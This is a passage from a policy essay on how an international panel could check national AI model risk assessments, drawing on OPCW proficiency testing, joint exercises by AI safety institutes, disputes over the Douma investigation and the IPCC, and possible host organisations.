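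The review panel couldn't set the value itself, because it doesn't test models. It could copy the OPCW's division of labour, with one national evaluator preparing the exercise, another grading it and the host body's secretariat coordinating. The panel would receive only the grades and the reasons for them. The OPCW awards an A to laboratories that do these jobs well, so they don't lose their status by helping. It also lets participants discuss the preliminary results and gives them two weeks to comment, which offers some protection against a biased grader.

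### What the AI institutes have done together

National AI institutes already test models together, though they don't grade each other. Their International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It ran joint exercises in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025.

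The February exercise tested whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and all the other members except the United States took part. The first two exercises showed that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes" (UK AISI, *International joint testing exercise*). Two honest institutes could therefore test the same model and reach different conclusions, which is a problem for State B.

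The same nine members took part in July, when the subject was AI agents. Singapore led tests of whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, using about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Two other models graded the agents' behaviour, and people checked the grades. One grading model disagreed with the people about 23% of the time and the other about 28%. In most languages the grading models were more lenient than the people because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. They also differed noticeably from each other, so two institutes could get different results by choosing different graders.

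Britain led the hacking half of the exercise. Its institute (UK AISI), Australia's and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on two public benchmarks. All three started with the same settings, including ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt, and then each changed different settings. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, reduced one model's accuracy but had little effect on the other's. The software bugs also appeared in these tests, and UK AISI thinks they may have made the models look less capable than they were.

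None of this was a proficiency test. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the aim as improving methods for testing agents, not ranking models. Nobody had established a correct score in advance. The institutes also agreed on their starting settings and divided up the work, whereas in a proficiency test each would choose its own settings and do all the work alone. Grading the institutes would have been premature because they were still finding out which settings mattered.

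The OPCW has been similarly cautious with biological toxins, such as ricin. Between 2016 and 2024 it ran seven exercises and a trial proficiency test. In March 2026 it reported that 21 of 26 laboratories got an A in a second trial, but the grades still didn't count towards designation. An official test of AI evaluators could also take years to develop, and AI models would change far more than toxins do in that time.

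The network has since begun to write down good practice, and in February 2026 it published a list of points on which its members agreed. One point, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, is that an evaluator may test either a model's best possible performance or its performance in expected use, depending on the purpose. A proficiency test would have to specify which of the two to measure, or a participant could get a low score because it measured the other.

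The network's first full guidance document followed later in the year. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document explains how to choose benchmarks, make evaluations comparable, improve elicitation step by step and keep proper logs. The guidance is for third-party evaluators and isn't binding, but an organiser could use it to decide what participants should report.

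China and Russia don't belong to the network, which limits its use under an agreement between rivals. The United States also has political aims for the network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists countering "authoritarian influence" among the reasons for American participation. The OPCW's tests are more useful to states that distrust each other because all the treaty's members can nominate laboratories.

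### Passing the test and doing the job

A pass shows that an evaluator can test well, but not that it did so in a particular assessment. State A's evaluator could get an excellent z-score and still test State A's own model badly. For example, it could give its best staff two weeks with the reference model, then give two junior colleagues four days with the real one.

Chemists have a milder version of this problem. Thompson and colleagues note that laboratories use their scores to impress customers, which pressures staff to excel in the test instead of checking their routine work. Organisers usually can't detect this. A scientist at Britain's defence laboratory, quoted in Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*, describes the OPCW's 15-day test as stressful, with staff "working weekends and long hours".

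State A's incentives make the problem worse, because it would want a high score on the reference model to prove its competence and a low score on its own model to avoid restrictions. The OPCW designates laboratories to analyse samples on its behalf. Its system doesn't depend on laboratories judging their own governments, and designation doesn't oblige other states to believe what a laboratory reports about its own country.

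Blind samples are one possible answer. Thompson and colleagues mention that a laboratory occasionally receives test material that seems to come from a normal customer. For AI, a company could submit the reference model to State A's evaluator under a codename, as if it were a new product. But the evaluator might recognise the model from its answers, and the company would have to deceive its own government.

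A better method is to test a control alongside each real sample or model. When the OPCW sends out real samples, it also sends control samples to which it has added chemicals, and checks whether the laboratory identifies them. Under the OPCW's *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* (2015), a laboratory that does this work well can receive an A in the next proficiency test without taking it. An AI agreement could require State A to run a reference model through the same tests, with the same settings, whenever it assessed a new model, and to file both sets of results. If the reference model scored 44% instead of 62%, the panel would have good reason to distrust the new model's score.

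This addresses the objection because it provides evidence about the assessment itself. State A could still try harder with the control than with the new model, although the transcripts and computer logs would show whether the control had received more attempts or better tools. A good result for the control also wouldn't prove that the settings suited the new model. In the July 2025 exercise, a higher temperature hurt one model but barely affected the other.

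Repeating the test every year makes it harder to pass by luck. Suppose a mediocre evaluator has a 50% chance of an A in each round and a 30% chance of a B. It would have a 35% chance of qualifying under the OPCW's rule for three consecutive tests. A good evaluator, with a 90% chance of an A and an 8% chance of a B, would have a 92% chance. Repetition can also reveal a decline. A Japanese military laboratory got an A in 2023, then two Cs and a B in its next three tests. But an evaluator that makes a special effort for one test can do so for three. Annual rounds may also be too slow for AI.

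Accreditation covers more of the routine work. The OPCW's designated laboratories must have a quality system that meets an international standard, and an outside body must accredit them for this type of analysis. An accreditor could check whether State A's evaluator had written rules for elicitation, kept complete logs and followed the same procedure for every model. To do this properly, the accreditor would need access to some confidential records. An inspection of ordinary cases could also miss an assessment in which a minister had asked for a quick answer.

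Proficiency tests therefore can't replace repeating or inspecting an evaluator's work, but they could help the panel choose what to inspect. A score of −3.6 would give State B a reason to disregard State A's findings of low uplift without seeing any of State A's secrets. A good score would make it less likely that a low uplift figure was due to incompetence, but no less likely that it was due to neglect or dishonesty, so the panel would still need its random checks of transcripts.

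## What happens when governments attack an expert panel's findings?

Even if State A's evaluator passes every proficiency test, the panel might find the evaluator's assessment of a particular model too weak. State A could accept this finding and run a larger trial, or it could attack the panel, which may be easier. The table lists five ways to attack a panel, each with an example involving another expert body.

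| Method | Example | Does the attacker have to discuss the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing support or money | The United States declined to back the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* | No |
| Blocking a mandate | Russia vetoed the renewal of an inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria | No |
| Challenging the people | Ukraine objected to the expert whom Russia had nominated to the UN's AI panel | No |
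| Disputing the evidence | Syria and Russia argued that rebels had staged a chemical attack in Douma | Yes |
| Starting a rival process | The head of a Russian foundation presented his own investigation of Douma at the UN | Yes, but the attacker chooses which evidence |

Governments have also removed the person in charge. In 2002 the OPCW's member states dismissed its first Director-General, José Bustani, and an international tribunal later found that they had acted at "the insistent request of the United States".

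### Russia's vetoes in 2017

In August 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a team from the UN and the OPCW that identified who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. Russia, Syria's main ally, supported it. Sanders-Zakre reports in *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* that after the investigators blamed the Syrian government for some of the attacks, Russia rejected their findings and said the process needed substantial reform.

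In October 2017 the team was about to report on a sarin attack that had killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Sheikhoun, and its mandate would expire three weeks later. Gulf Times' *Russia vetoes inquiry over Syria gas attacks* reports that Russia wanted to discuss the findings before voting on a renewal. On October 24, two days before the report's deadline, Russia vetoed the renewal, although 11 of the council's 15 members voted for it. The team then blamed the Syrian government for the attack. Russia vetoed another renewal on November 16 and a 30-day extension the next day. Russia's alternative won only four votes.

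Governments can reasonably want to read a team's work before renewing its mandate, but voting afterward also lets them punish the team for its findings. An AI agreement could avoid this by letting the panel's mandate continue unless a large majority voted to end it.

The vetoes delayed the work but didn't end it. In June 2018 the OPCW's member states, none of which has a veto there, told its staff to identify the perpetrators. A new Investigation and Identification Team started work a year later, 19 months after the joint inquiry closed. Analysts the new team consulted saw a possible link between the inquiry's closure and a spike in reported chemical attacks in early 2018, though the Syrian army was also beginning a major offensive at the time.

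### The dispute over Douma

During that offensive, on April 7, 2018, dozens of people died in Douma, a besieged town near Damascus. A gas cylinder lay on the roof of the building where most of them were found, and another lay on a bed in a building nearby. Syria and Russia said that armed groups and rescue workers had staged the scene.

An OPCW fact-finding mission examined the buildings at least two weeks after the attack. In March 2019 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that somebody had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon. Its mandate did not allow it to identify who was responsible.

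Two inspectors disagreed with the mission's findings. Ian Henderson argued in an engineering assessment, which appeared on a website in May 2019, that somebody had probably placed the cylinders by hand. Brendan Whelan had drafted much of the mission's interim report and left the OPCW before the final one. In a partisan account of the affair, Whelan (2026) accuses the OPCW of leaving out two important findings. He writes that German toxicologists had ruled out chlorine as the cause of more than 40 deaths, and that levels of trichlorophenol, a chemical that chlorine can produce, were no higher than in the natural environment.

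The OPCW gave its fullest answer in January 2023, when the new team published its report on Douma. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, and that chlorine from the one on the roof had killed 43 people. According to OPCW (2023), the team brought in specialists with no previous role in the case, including a chemist, a toxicologist and two experts on falling objects. It also used a third laboratory, reviewed more than 19,000 files and examined in detail whether the attack had been staged.

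Chlorine gas disappears within hours, so chemists look for what it leaves behind. The gas reacts with phenols, found in materials such as concrete, and adds chlorine atoms to them one at a time. Bleach can also add up to three, which produces trichlorophenol. Adding a fourth is much harder, and the scientific literature contains no case of bleach doing it. Laboratories found the compound with four chlorine atoms in concrete from the room under the rooftop cylinder, and in a pillow cover and paint flakes from the second building.

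Some pesticides contain this compound as an impurity, but their main ingredient has five chlorine atoms, and the laboratories didn't find that ingredient in these samples. A control sample taken 20 metres from the first building contained no reportable amount of any of these chlorinated compounds, which counts against Whelan's argument about natural levels.

The evidence has one weak point, at the building where people died. The four-atom compound found there came from a sample that a third party collected the next day and that reached an OPCW laboratory in late July. The team says it could reconstruct who held the sample in between. The laboratory reported trichlorophenol, which bleach can also produce, in the mission's own sample from the edge of the crater.

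But the mission itself had collected the pillow cover and the paint. It had also taken conifer wood from the first building's basement, which contained two compounds that no single chemical except chlorine gas would produce together. Scientists didn't generally know about this signature until the Douma investigation revealed it, so hoaxers would hardly have thought to fake it. A video taken an hour after the attack shows frost on the rooftop cylinder, as expected if compressed gas had just escaped.

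On Henderson's point, specialists simulated almost 80,000 trajectories, and two institutions ran trials with falling cylinders. Nobody could re-examine the original cylinders. Syria told the OPCW in 2018 that it was keeping them in a secure place, then in 2021 that they had been destroyed.

To investigate the deaths, the new toxicologist compared anonymised accounts from 55 people with the expected effects of chlorine, and the team obtained two separate models of how the gas had spread through the building. The evidence for a chlorine attack is much stronger than the evidence for staging. Still, if Whelan is right that the OPCW left out the German opinion in 2019, it would have been better to publish that opinion and explain why the OPCW disagreed.

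### How the OPCW treated its critics

After Henderson's assessment leaked, the OPCW had outside investigators look into breaches of confidentiality. They interviewed 29 people. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), Henderson had given highly classified material to university professors on a USB drive, and Whelan had discussed secret information with staff who had no need to know it. The investigators found too little evidence to say that either man had sent the assessment to the website.

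The OPCW also argued that neither man knew enough to judge the final report. Henderson had never been a formal member of the mission. Whelan had approved the interim report in writing and left in August 2018, before the mission did most of its analysis. This is a fair reason to give their views less weight, but it doesn't address their technical points.

Whelan says he wrote to the Director-General in March 2019 to ask for a meeting. In June he received a letter reminding him of his secrecy agreement. He also quotes an internal email telling two of his former colleagues that the Director-General's instructions were "to not engage with this person". The OPCW later gave that email to a tribunal.

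The tribunal, which hears employment disputes at international organisations, ruled in late 2025 that the OPCW had not followed due process when it disciplined Whelan. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026), by a writer highly critical of Whelan, reports that Whelan received €20,000 of the €350,000 he had sought. The judges didn't rule on what happened in Douma, but Whelan's supporters presented the decision as a vindication. An organisation that treats a critic unfairly can help its opponents even when it is right about the evidence.

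Russia used the dispute to its advantage. In January 2020 it held an informal meeting of Security Council members, where Henderson spoke by video. Maxim Grigoriev, the director of a Russian foundation, said there that the attack had been faked (Security Council Report (2020)). Russia had the proceedings circulated as a UN document, United Nations (2020), which includes Grigoriev's account of his own investigation. A rival inquiry like this can be useful without convincing many people, because it gives friendly governments something official-looking to cite.

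### The climate panel's real mistake

The IPCC faced a different kind of hostile scrutiny in November 2009, when stolen emails from researchers at the University of East Anglia appeared online shortly before a climate summit in Copenhagen. Critics accused the researchers of manipulating data. Inquiries later cleared them of dishonesty but criticised their reluctance to share information.

Critics then found a real error in the IPCC's 2007 report. One paragraph in a volume of more than 900 pages gave a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear "by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner". The glaciers were shrinking, but far more slowly than that. Raloff's *IPCC admits Himalayan glacier error* reports that the IPCC conceded it had not properly applied its "clear and well-established standards of evidence". The IPCC took more than a month to respond, according to Skeptical Science,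 a website that defends mainstream climate science.

RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, argued that the claim was hardly central because it was missing from the summary for policymakers and the overall synthesis. It also suggested that somebody had added the claim after the reviewers read the drafts. The later official review undermined that suggestion. Deccan Herald (2010) reports that the review found the IPCC had failed to take account of reviewers' comments or to check the existing literature, which suggests that reviewers had seen the problem.

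In March 2010, the UN and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, had asked the InterAcademy Council, which represents many of the world's science academies, to conduct that review. The council reported at the end of August. It examined the IPCC's procedures, not its scientific conclusions.

Science News' *Academies recommend that IPCC make changes* lists several reforms the council recommended: more openness about how the IPCC reaches decisions, limited terms for its eight most senior officials, and an executive committee that could act between annual meetings. Such a committee might have corrected the glacier claim sooner. The council also wanted the IPCC to give more room to alternative views.

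Critics had accused Pachauri of conflicts of interest because of his work with energy companies. The council had no mandate to investigate the accusation, but it found that the IPCC lacked a rigorous conflict-of-interest policy and recommended one covering everyone who prepared its reports. It also considered 12 years too long for a chair to serve. Pachauri welcomed the recommendations but declined to resign, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC in for change of climate*.

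Some of the people attacking the IPCC wanted to discredit climate science, but they were right about the glaciers and had a valid complaint about the procedures. Banerjee and Collins (2010), in *Anatomy of IPCC's Mistake on Himalayan Glaciers and Year 2035*, call the criticism of the review process warranted and note that it didn't come only from sceptics. If an AI panel dismissed every complaint from State A as self-serving, it would miss its own mistakes.

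### The United States and the two AI panels

The first full *International AI Safety Report*, in 2025, listed the US Department of Commerce among its contributors. The United States commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but, as Bengio confirmed, declined to back the final version, which was published anyway. The administration gave no public reason, and it's unclear whether it disliked the contents or was simply withdrawing from international projects.

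The administration was more explicit about the UN's AI panel. In February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's members, which made each country's vote public. The list passed with 117 countries in favour, including Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained (WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026)). The other 72 of the UN's 193 members didn't vote, which doesn't necessarily mean they objected.

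The American delegate cited sovereignty and called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" a technology that would decide economic and strategic competition.

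The panel has no regulatory power, and it had not yet published any findings to dispute. The American objection would be more serious against a review panel, whose verdicts could lead to restrictions on a company's product. Russia made a similar argument about Douma when the OPCW asked it for information in 2022. It replied that the member states had exceeded their legal powers in 2018 and that it therefore had no duty to cooperate. A government can make this argument without addressing the evidence. The best defence is a treaty in which State A has expressly agreed to the review panel's powers, though State A could still withdraw from it.

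Other countries had narrower concerns. Ukraine objected to Russia's nominee because the nominee helped run a large state-owned bank, but still joined a European statement welcoming the panel. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, regretted the vote and asked for fair inclusion in decisions about AI. Iran wanted the panel to hear developing countries' views. A panel can answer objections like these by changing its membership or procedures, but such changes can't satisfy a government that thinks the panel shouldn't exist.

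Neither AI panel needed American approval to publish, but a review panel would depend much more on American cooperation. The White House suspended that cooperation even for Britain's testers in September 2026.

### Which protections work?

Published methods and data do little to persuade the accused government, but undecided governments can check them. Readers of the OPCW's 2023 report can see why its chemist rejected bleach and pesticides, and can look for flaws such as the third party's sample. Al-Bab argues that the OPCW had earlier relied on people trusting its experts, which left it vulnerable when activists offered a different story. People were also able to find the glacier error because the IPCC had published the claim.

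A panel could also ask governments to approve its findings, as the IPCC does with its summaries, so that they can't easily disown them later. But Oweke notes that IPCC assessments take six to seven years and that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. State A could also weaken the findings about itself. Having governments approve only the panel's methods, before the first review, would avoid both problems.

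Recording dissent might have helped the OPCW. If it had published the inspectors' objections in 2019 with its replies, Russia would have quoted the objections, but nobody could have claimed to be exposing them. At the February vote, Britain urged the UN's AI panel to decide how it would handle disagreements and to publish the procedure. A rule that let only current team members dissent would have excluded both Henderson and Whelan when the final Douma report came out, so an AI panel should let anyone who worked substantially on a review submit a dissent, even after leaving. Objections that contain secrets could go to an independent official with the necessary clearance, so that leaking wouldn't be the only way to be heard.

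Independent replication is probably the strongest protection. The 2023 team used new specialists and a third laboratory, and its conclusions supported the 2019 report and went further. But the team belonged to the OPCW, so it couldn't remove suspicion of the organisation itself. An AI panel could ask a second group of reviewers, chosen by a different body, to read a disputed file without seeing the first group's verdict. To preserve the file, the agreement should oblige State A to keep its transcripts and logs until any dispute is over, and should let the panel count destroyed records against State A. Otherwise, State A could do what Syria did with the cylinders.

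A right of reply protects the panel as well as the state. The OPCW's 2023 team invited Syria to submit evidence and suggest lines of inquiry, and offered to meet its officials wherever they liked. Syria didn't answer. The OPCW published the request, so other governments could see that Syria had been given a chance to respond and hadn't taken it. The OPCW also published Syria's written questions about the leak inquiry (OPCW (2020)). A deadline of perhaps 30 days would prevent a state from using its right of reply to postpone the verdict.

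Fixed funding makes it harder for governments to cut off a panel's money. The UN's AI panel has relied on a few governments and a private foundation, any of which could stop giving. All UN members owe contributions to the UN's regular budget, and a member whose arrears reach two years' worth can lose its vote in the General Assembly. At the meeting that appointed the AI panel, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Togo, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to keep their votes. But a large contributor could still withhold more than a year's contributions without losing its vote, so a review panel would also need a reserve.

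### Defending a verdict that rests on secret evidence

When a report is confidential, a government that wants to discredit its findings can quote it selectively. In April 2018 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read from a confidential laboratory report on the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury. The laboratory had detected BZ, a chemical that incapacitates people but doesn't usually kill them. Lavrov suggested that the poison was BZ rather than the nerve agent Novichok. A few days later the OPCW explained that the BZ came from one of its control samples.

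The OPCW could settle that question in public because its explanation wasn't dangerous, but an AI panel often couldn't. Suppose the panel's virologist reads a transcript and decides that State A's model gave a novice correct instructions for a crucial step in growing a pathogen. State A's minister then announces that the instructions wouldn't have worked. To prove the minister wrong, the panel would have to publish the instructions or explain why they work, and either could help someone make a weapon. If the panel did neither, State B would have only two conflicting assertions to compare.

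It would help if a second group of cleared scientists attested to the panel's findings, but State A could attack that group too. The panel would also be vulnerable to leaks. One genuine page, taken out of context, could mislead the public, and the panel might be unable to release the pages that explained it.

To avoid some of this trouble, the panel should base each verdict on facts that are safe to publish wherever they are sufficient. Such facts are often enough to show that State A's testing was too weak. They include the 20 volunteers, the number of attempts at each question and the missing estimate of uncertainty, and anyone can check the reasoning based on them. A finding that the model is dangerous is more likely to depend on the model's outputs. The panel should state clearly which of its conclusions depend on evidence that other governments can't see.

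## Which international body could host the reviews?

A panel that has to defend a verdict based on secret evidence needs a host organisation to give it legal authority, employ its secretariat and keep its files safe. No existing organisation could do all of this for AI assessments today, so states would have to extend one, combine several or create a new one.

### What a host needs

A host needs a legal mandate to judge an individual state's risk assessment, so that the state can't dismiss its criticism as an abuse of power. The host's members must include the United States and China, where the leading AI developers are. Its staff need to understand both weapons and AI testing, and it needs a tested system for protecting secrets. It also has to finish each review within months, because companies replace their models quickly.

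Money should be a small problem. The workload estimated earlier, 50 reviews a year, would require about 23 full-time staff. At $250,000 per person, they would cost under $6 million a year. It matters more that no government under review should be able to cut off the funding or block a finding.

The table compares the candidates on most of these points.

| Candidate | Mandate | Are the United States and China both members? | Relevant skill | Protection of secrets | Can one state block decisions? |
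|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW | Chemical weapons, including toxins | Yes | Chemistry, testing laboratories | Strong | Not ordinary ones |
| IAEA | Nuclear and radiological matters | Yes | Nuclear science, peer review | Strong | No |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons, but no body to check compliance | Yes | A handful of permanent staff | No system for secret evidence | Yes |
| UN AI panel | Surveys of AI science, with no power to review states | Both belong to the UN, but the United States voted against the panel | AI research | Not designed for classified files | No |
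| Network of AI institutes | None over its members | Only the United States | Testing AI models | Depends on each institute | Probably, since it works by agreement |
| New agency | Whatever its treaty gives it | Unknown | It would have to recruit | It would have to build a system | Depends on the treaty |
| Small agreement | Whatever its members accept | Yes, if it is to be useful | The members' own evaluators | Negotiable | Possibly |

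The network of AI institutes has the most relevant skill, but its ten members would be reviewing their own assessments, and China has no reason to accept a verdict from a group that excludes it. Nearly every country belongs to the UN, and the General Assembly could widen the UN panel's remit by a vote that no country can veto. But an Assembly resolution couldn't oblige State A to hand over its evidence. Both bodies could supply methods or reviewers to another host.

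### The OPCW and the IAEA

The OPCW is the best existing body to host reviews of chemical uplift. It already handles confidential declarations from rival states and runs proficiency tests that they accept. It also has experience as a target of espionage. In April 2018 the Dutch government expelled four Russian intelligence officers who had parked a car full of hacking equipment next to the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague.

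The Chemical Weapons Convention covers toxins produced by living things, such as ricin, so an OPCW panel could review tests about them, but not tests about viruses or bacteria. Member states would have to amend the treaty to change that. They can take ordinary decisions by a two-thirds vote, but a single vote against an amendment defeats it.

A separate agreement could avoid the amendment by using the OPCW only as a secretariat. The Convention on Nuclear Safety is a separate treaty, but the IAEA provides the secretariat for its review meetings. An AI agreement could similarly pay the OPCW for offices, secure storage and administrative staff, while the panel took its authority from the new agreement. The OPCW's members would still have to approve this arrangement, and some might object to spending staff time on biology.

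The IAEA has similar advantages and more experience of peer review, but it covers the weapons for which AI help probably matters least to a small group. Good instructions for a nuclear bomb are useless without enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make and which governments and the IAEA watch closely. Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material with ordinary explosives or by other means, are easier to make, and Gupta and colleagues found uplift for them. The IAEA could supply specialists on both, but it would be an odd choice to lead a review mainly concerned with pathogens.

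### The Biological Weapons Convention

Biological weapons cause the most concern because a pathogen can spread far beyond the place of the attack. But the Biological Weapons Convention has no organisation to check compliance. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state or an ally may have a veto. Diplomats spent years negotiating rules that would have added inspections to the treaty, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001 and the talks stopped.

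The convention's members set up a working group in 2022 to try again. It covers seven subjects, including compliance, science and national implementation. It also has to recommend how to create two permanent mechanisms, one to review science and technology and one to support international cooperation in peaceful biology. According to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), the group's December 2025 session ended without a final report. The members added a session in February 2026, met again in August, and have one week of talks left, from December 7 to 11, 2026.

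Richard Guthrie's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that delegations had agreed, at least informally, to 93.5% of the draft report by the end of August. But any state can go back on a paragraph until all of them accept the whole text, so the figure overstates how close the talks are to success. On the first day of the August talks, several delegations refused to confirm wording that they had accepted in private. The chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, adjourned early and told them to "think about if they want to be serious".

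The group works by consensus, so every member has a veto in practice. Guthrie identifies Iran and Russia as the two countries that had raised objections in recent sessions. But in August, only the United States would not join a consensus on wording about geographical balance among the scientific experts. It also opposed letting donors other than member states, such as the European Union, pay into a fund for cooperation. The Netherlands replied that it would be unlikely to contribute if the EU couldn't. A review panel that relied on such a fund could lose money in a dispute unrelated to its work.

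Members also have a long-standing dispute over export controls. Some want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others want to keep the right to refuse exports that could contribute to weapons. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that this was still deeply contested after the August session. If the convention hosted an AI panel, a state could hold up the panel's budget or rules to get its way on export licences.

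### What the draft would create

The draft science mechanism has a Review Group and a Reporting Committee, and could set up temporary working groups on particular subjects. Experts would serve as individuals. The chair's earlier proposal for the mechanism's reporting powers borrowed from the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025). In August the delegations agreed that the Review Group should report to member states every year and give a compilation of its work to the conference that reviews the treaty every five years.

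They had not settled what should happen if an expert hid a conflict of interest, or whether to blame the state that nominated the expert. The chair also postponed the larger question of how much the mechanism would have to decide by consensus. According to a United Nations transcript, draft text he read out in August would let the review conference decide whether to renew the mechanism's mandate. If that decision needed consensus, one state could end the mechanism by refusing to renew it, much as Russia ended the inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria.

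The mechanism would give advice. It could probably help write a standard for tests of biological uplift, but it would have no power to demand State A's assessment or find fault with it.

Another working group, open to all members, would handle compliance. By the end of August, the delegations had agreed on almost all the points this group might discuss. One difficult question earlier that week had been whether any resulting arrangements could be legally binding. India wanted any arrangement to apply to every member in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner". An AI panel could meet that condition if it used the same rules for everyone, even if most of its work concerned a few countries with leading developers.

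Mexico's suggestion came closest to a review panel. It would let the compliance group use relevant work from the science mechanism when discussing whether states were keeping their promises. CBW Events reports that delegations reached no conclusion in December 2025 and that the chair asked Mexico, Pakistan and Russia to find new wording. Even with Mexico's wording, the scientists would be informing a discussion among governments, whereas the experts on an AI panel would reach their own finding.

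If the working group succeeds in December, the 2027 review conference could approve its recommendations. The chair wants that conference to put parts of the package into effect immediately, since the next one isn't until 2032. The compliance group would only be starting its discussions in 2027, so the convention could hardly review State A's biology tests before the end of the decade.

If the group fails, it may lose what it has already agreed. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie's *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026) notes that some individual delegates were already wondering about using another forum, and suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. The Protocol could suit investigations of attacks, but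 it would fit much less naturally with testing a chatbot before anybody has used a weapon.

### A more ambitious plan for the convention

*Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Zakaria and Naik, 2025), a paper for the International Science Council, proposes a body to assess each member's compliance. It could be the convention's existing support unit or a new independent organisation. It would combine members' voluntary declarations, public information, the reports that governments already make to the World Health Organization and the UN, and some on-site checks.

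The body would place each state on a scale, with grades such as "in compliance", "in process of building compliance" and "purposeful non-compliance". A state could appeal its grade. Zakaria and Naik want a scale because some governments fail to meet their obligations because they lack money or trained people. Those governments would get help, and the body would look more closely at countries with more advanced biological research.

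Their plan comes closer to an AI review than the working group's draft does. They list requirements that states might have to meet, including assessing the risks of new biological design tools, which are AI models that help scientists design proteins or other biological molecules. If the members adopted this requirement and extended it to general chatbots, a national assessment of biological uplift could become part of each state's evidence of compliance.

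The scale would be hard to apply because a reviewer can see that State A's trial had 20 volunteers, but can't tell from the trial whether State A chose that number to save money or to avoid finding uplift. An AI panel should therefore grade the testing and let governments, which may have intelligence about the motive, judge whether the "purposeful" label applies. Zakaria and Naik also acknowledge that countries don't agree on what verification means under the convention, so their body would first need a consensus that has been missing since 2001.

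### What the Trieste simulation tested

In February 2024, the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, and the US National Academies tested an advisory mechanism for the convention at a meeting in Trieste, Italy. There, 38 technical experts from 32 countries discussed how AI might affect biological security and international cooperation.

The organisers simulated a hybrid design, with an open-ended body and a smaller group of experts, to work through practical questions such as how to choose a topic, find a diverse group of experts and decide how open the process should be. The experts' conclusions became a technical report, written as though by a scientific adviser to the convention. The report stressed the need for continuous monitoring of AI. According to the InterAcademy Partnership, a companion report on the procedure concluded that such a mechanism was feasible and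 valuable.

The exercise is evidence that a varied group can agree on a scientific summary of AI and biology within a few days. It is much weaker evidence about how a review panel would work, because nobody in Trieste had to judge a government's tests or read secret transcripts, and no company's product depended on the outcome. The organisers also assessed their own exercise. More than two years later, diplomats were still negotiating how to choose the experts, which suggests that agreement among governments takes longer than agreement among scientists.

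A better simulation for an AI panel would use an invented national assessment with several planted faults. Half the participants could work for the imaginary state, with instructions to defend the assessment and withhold whatever information the rules allowed them to. The organisers could count how many faults the reviewers found, as Schroter and colleagues did with medical papers. The exercise wouldn't need a treaty or any dangerous information, and an academy could run it in a week.

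### What the United States and China have agreed

No host will matter much unless the United States and China both use it. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements that they agreed in September to a dialogue and an incident channel. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue".

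In November, before the two presidents met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the part of the talks most relevant to a review panel, because if the two governments compared how they test models, they might find that they agree on basic points, such as how to report elicitation or the size of a trial. Those points could become the first draft of a common standard.

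Exchanging methods is still far from exchanging results. The incident channel would not fill this gap, because it is for problems that have already happened.

Reports from Shenzhen are mixed. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement on minimum safety measures, but also says that Washington tightened its controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Both outlets give few details. If these reports are right, the present American government is more likely to accept a narrow arrangement with China than a worldwide agency, though it hasn't offered to let either one review its tests.

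### A new agency or a small agreement?

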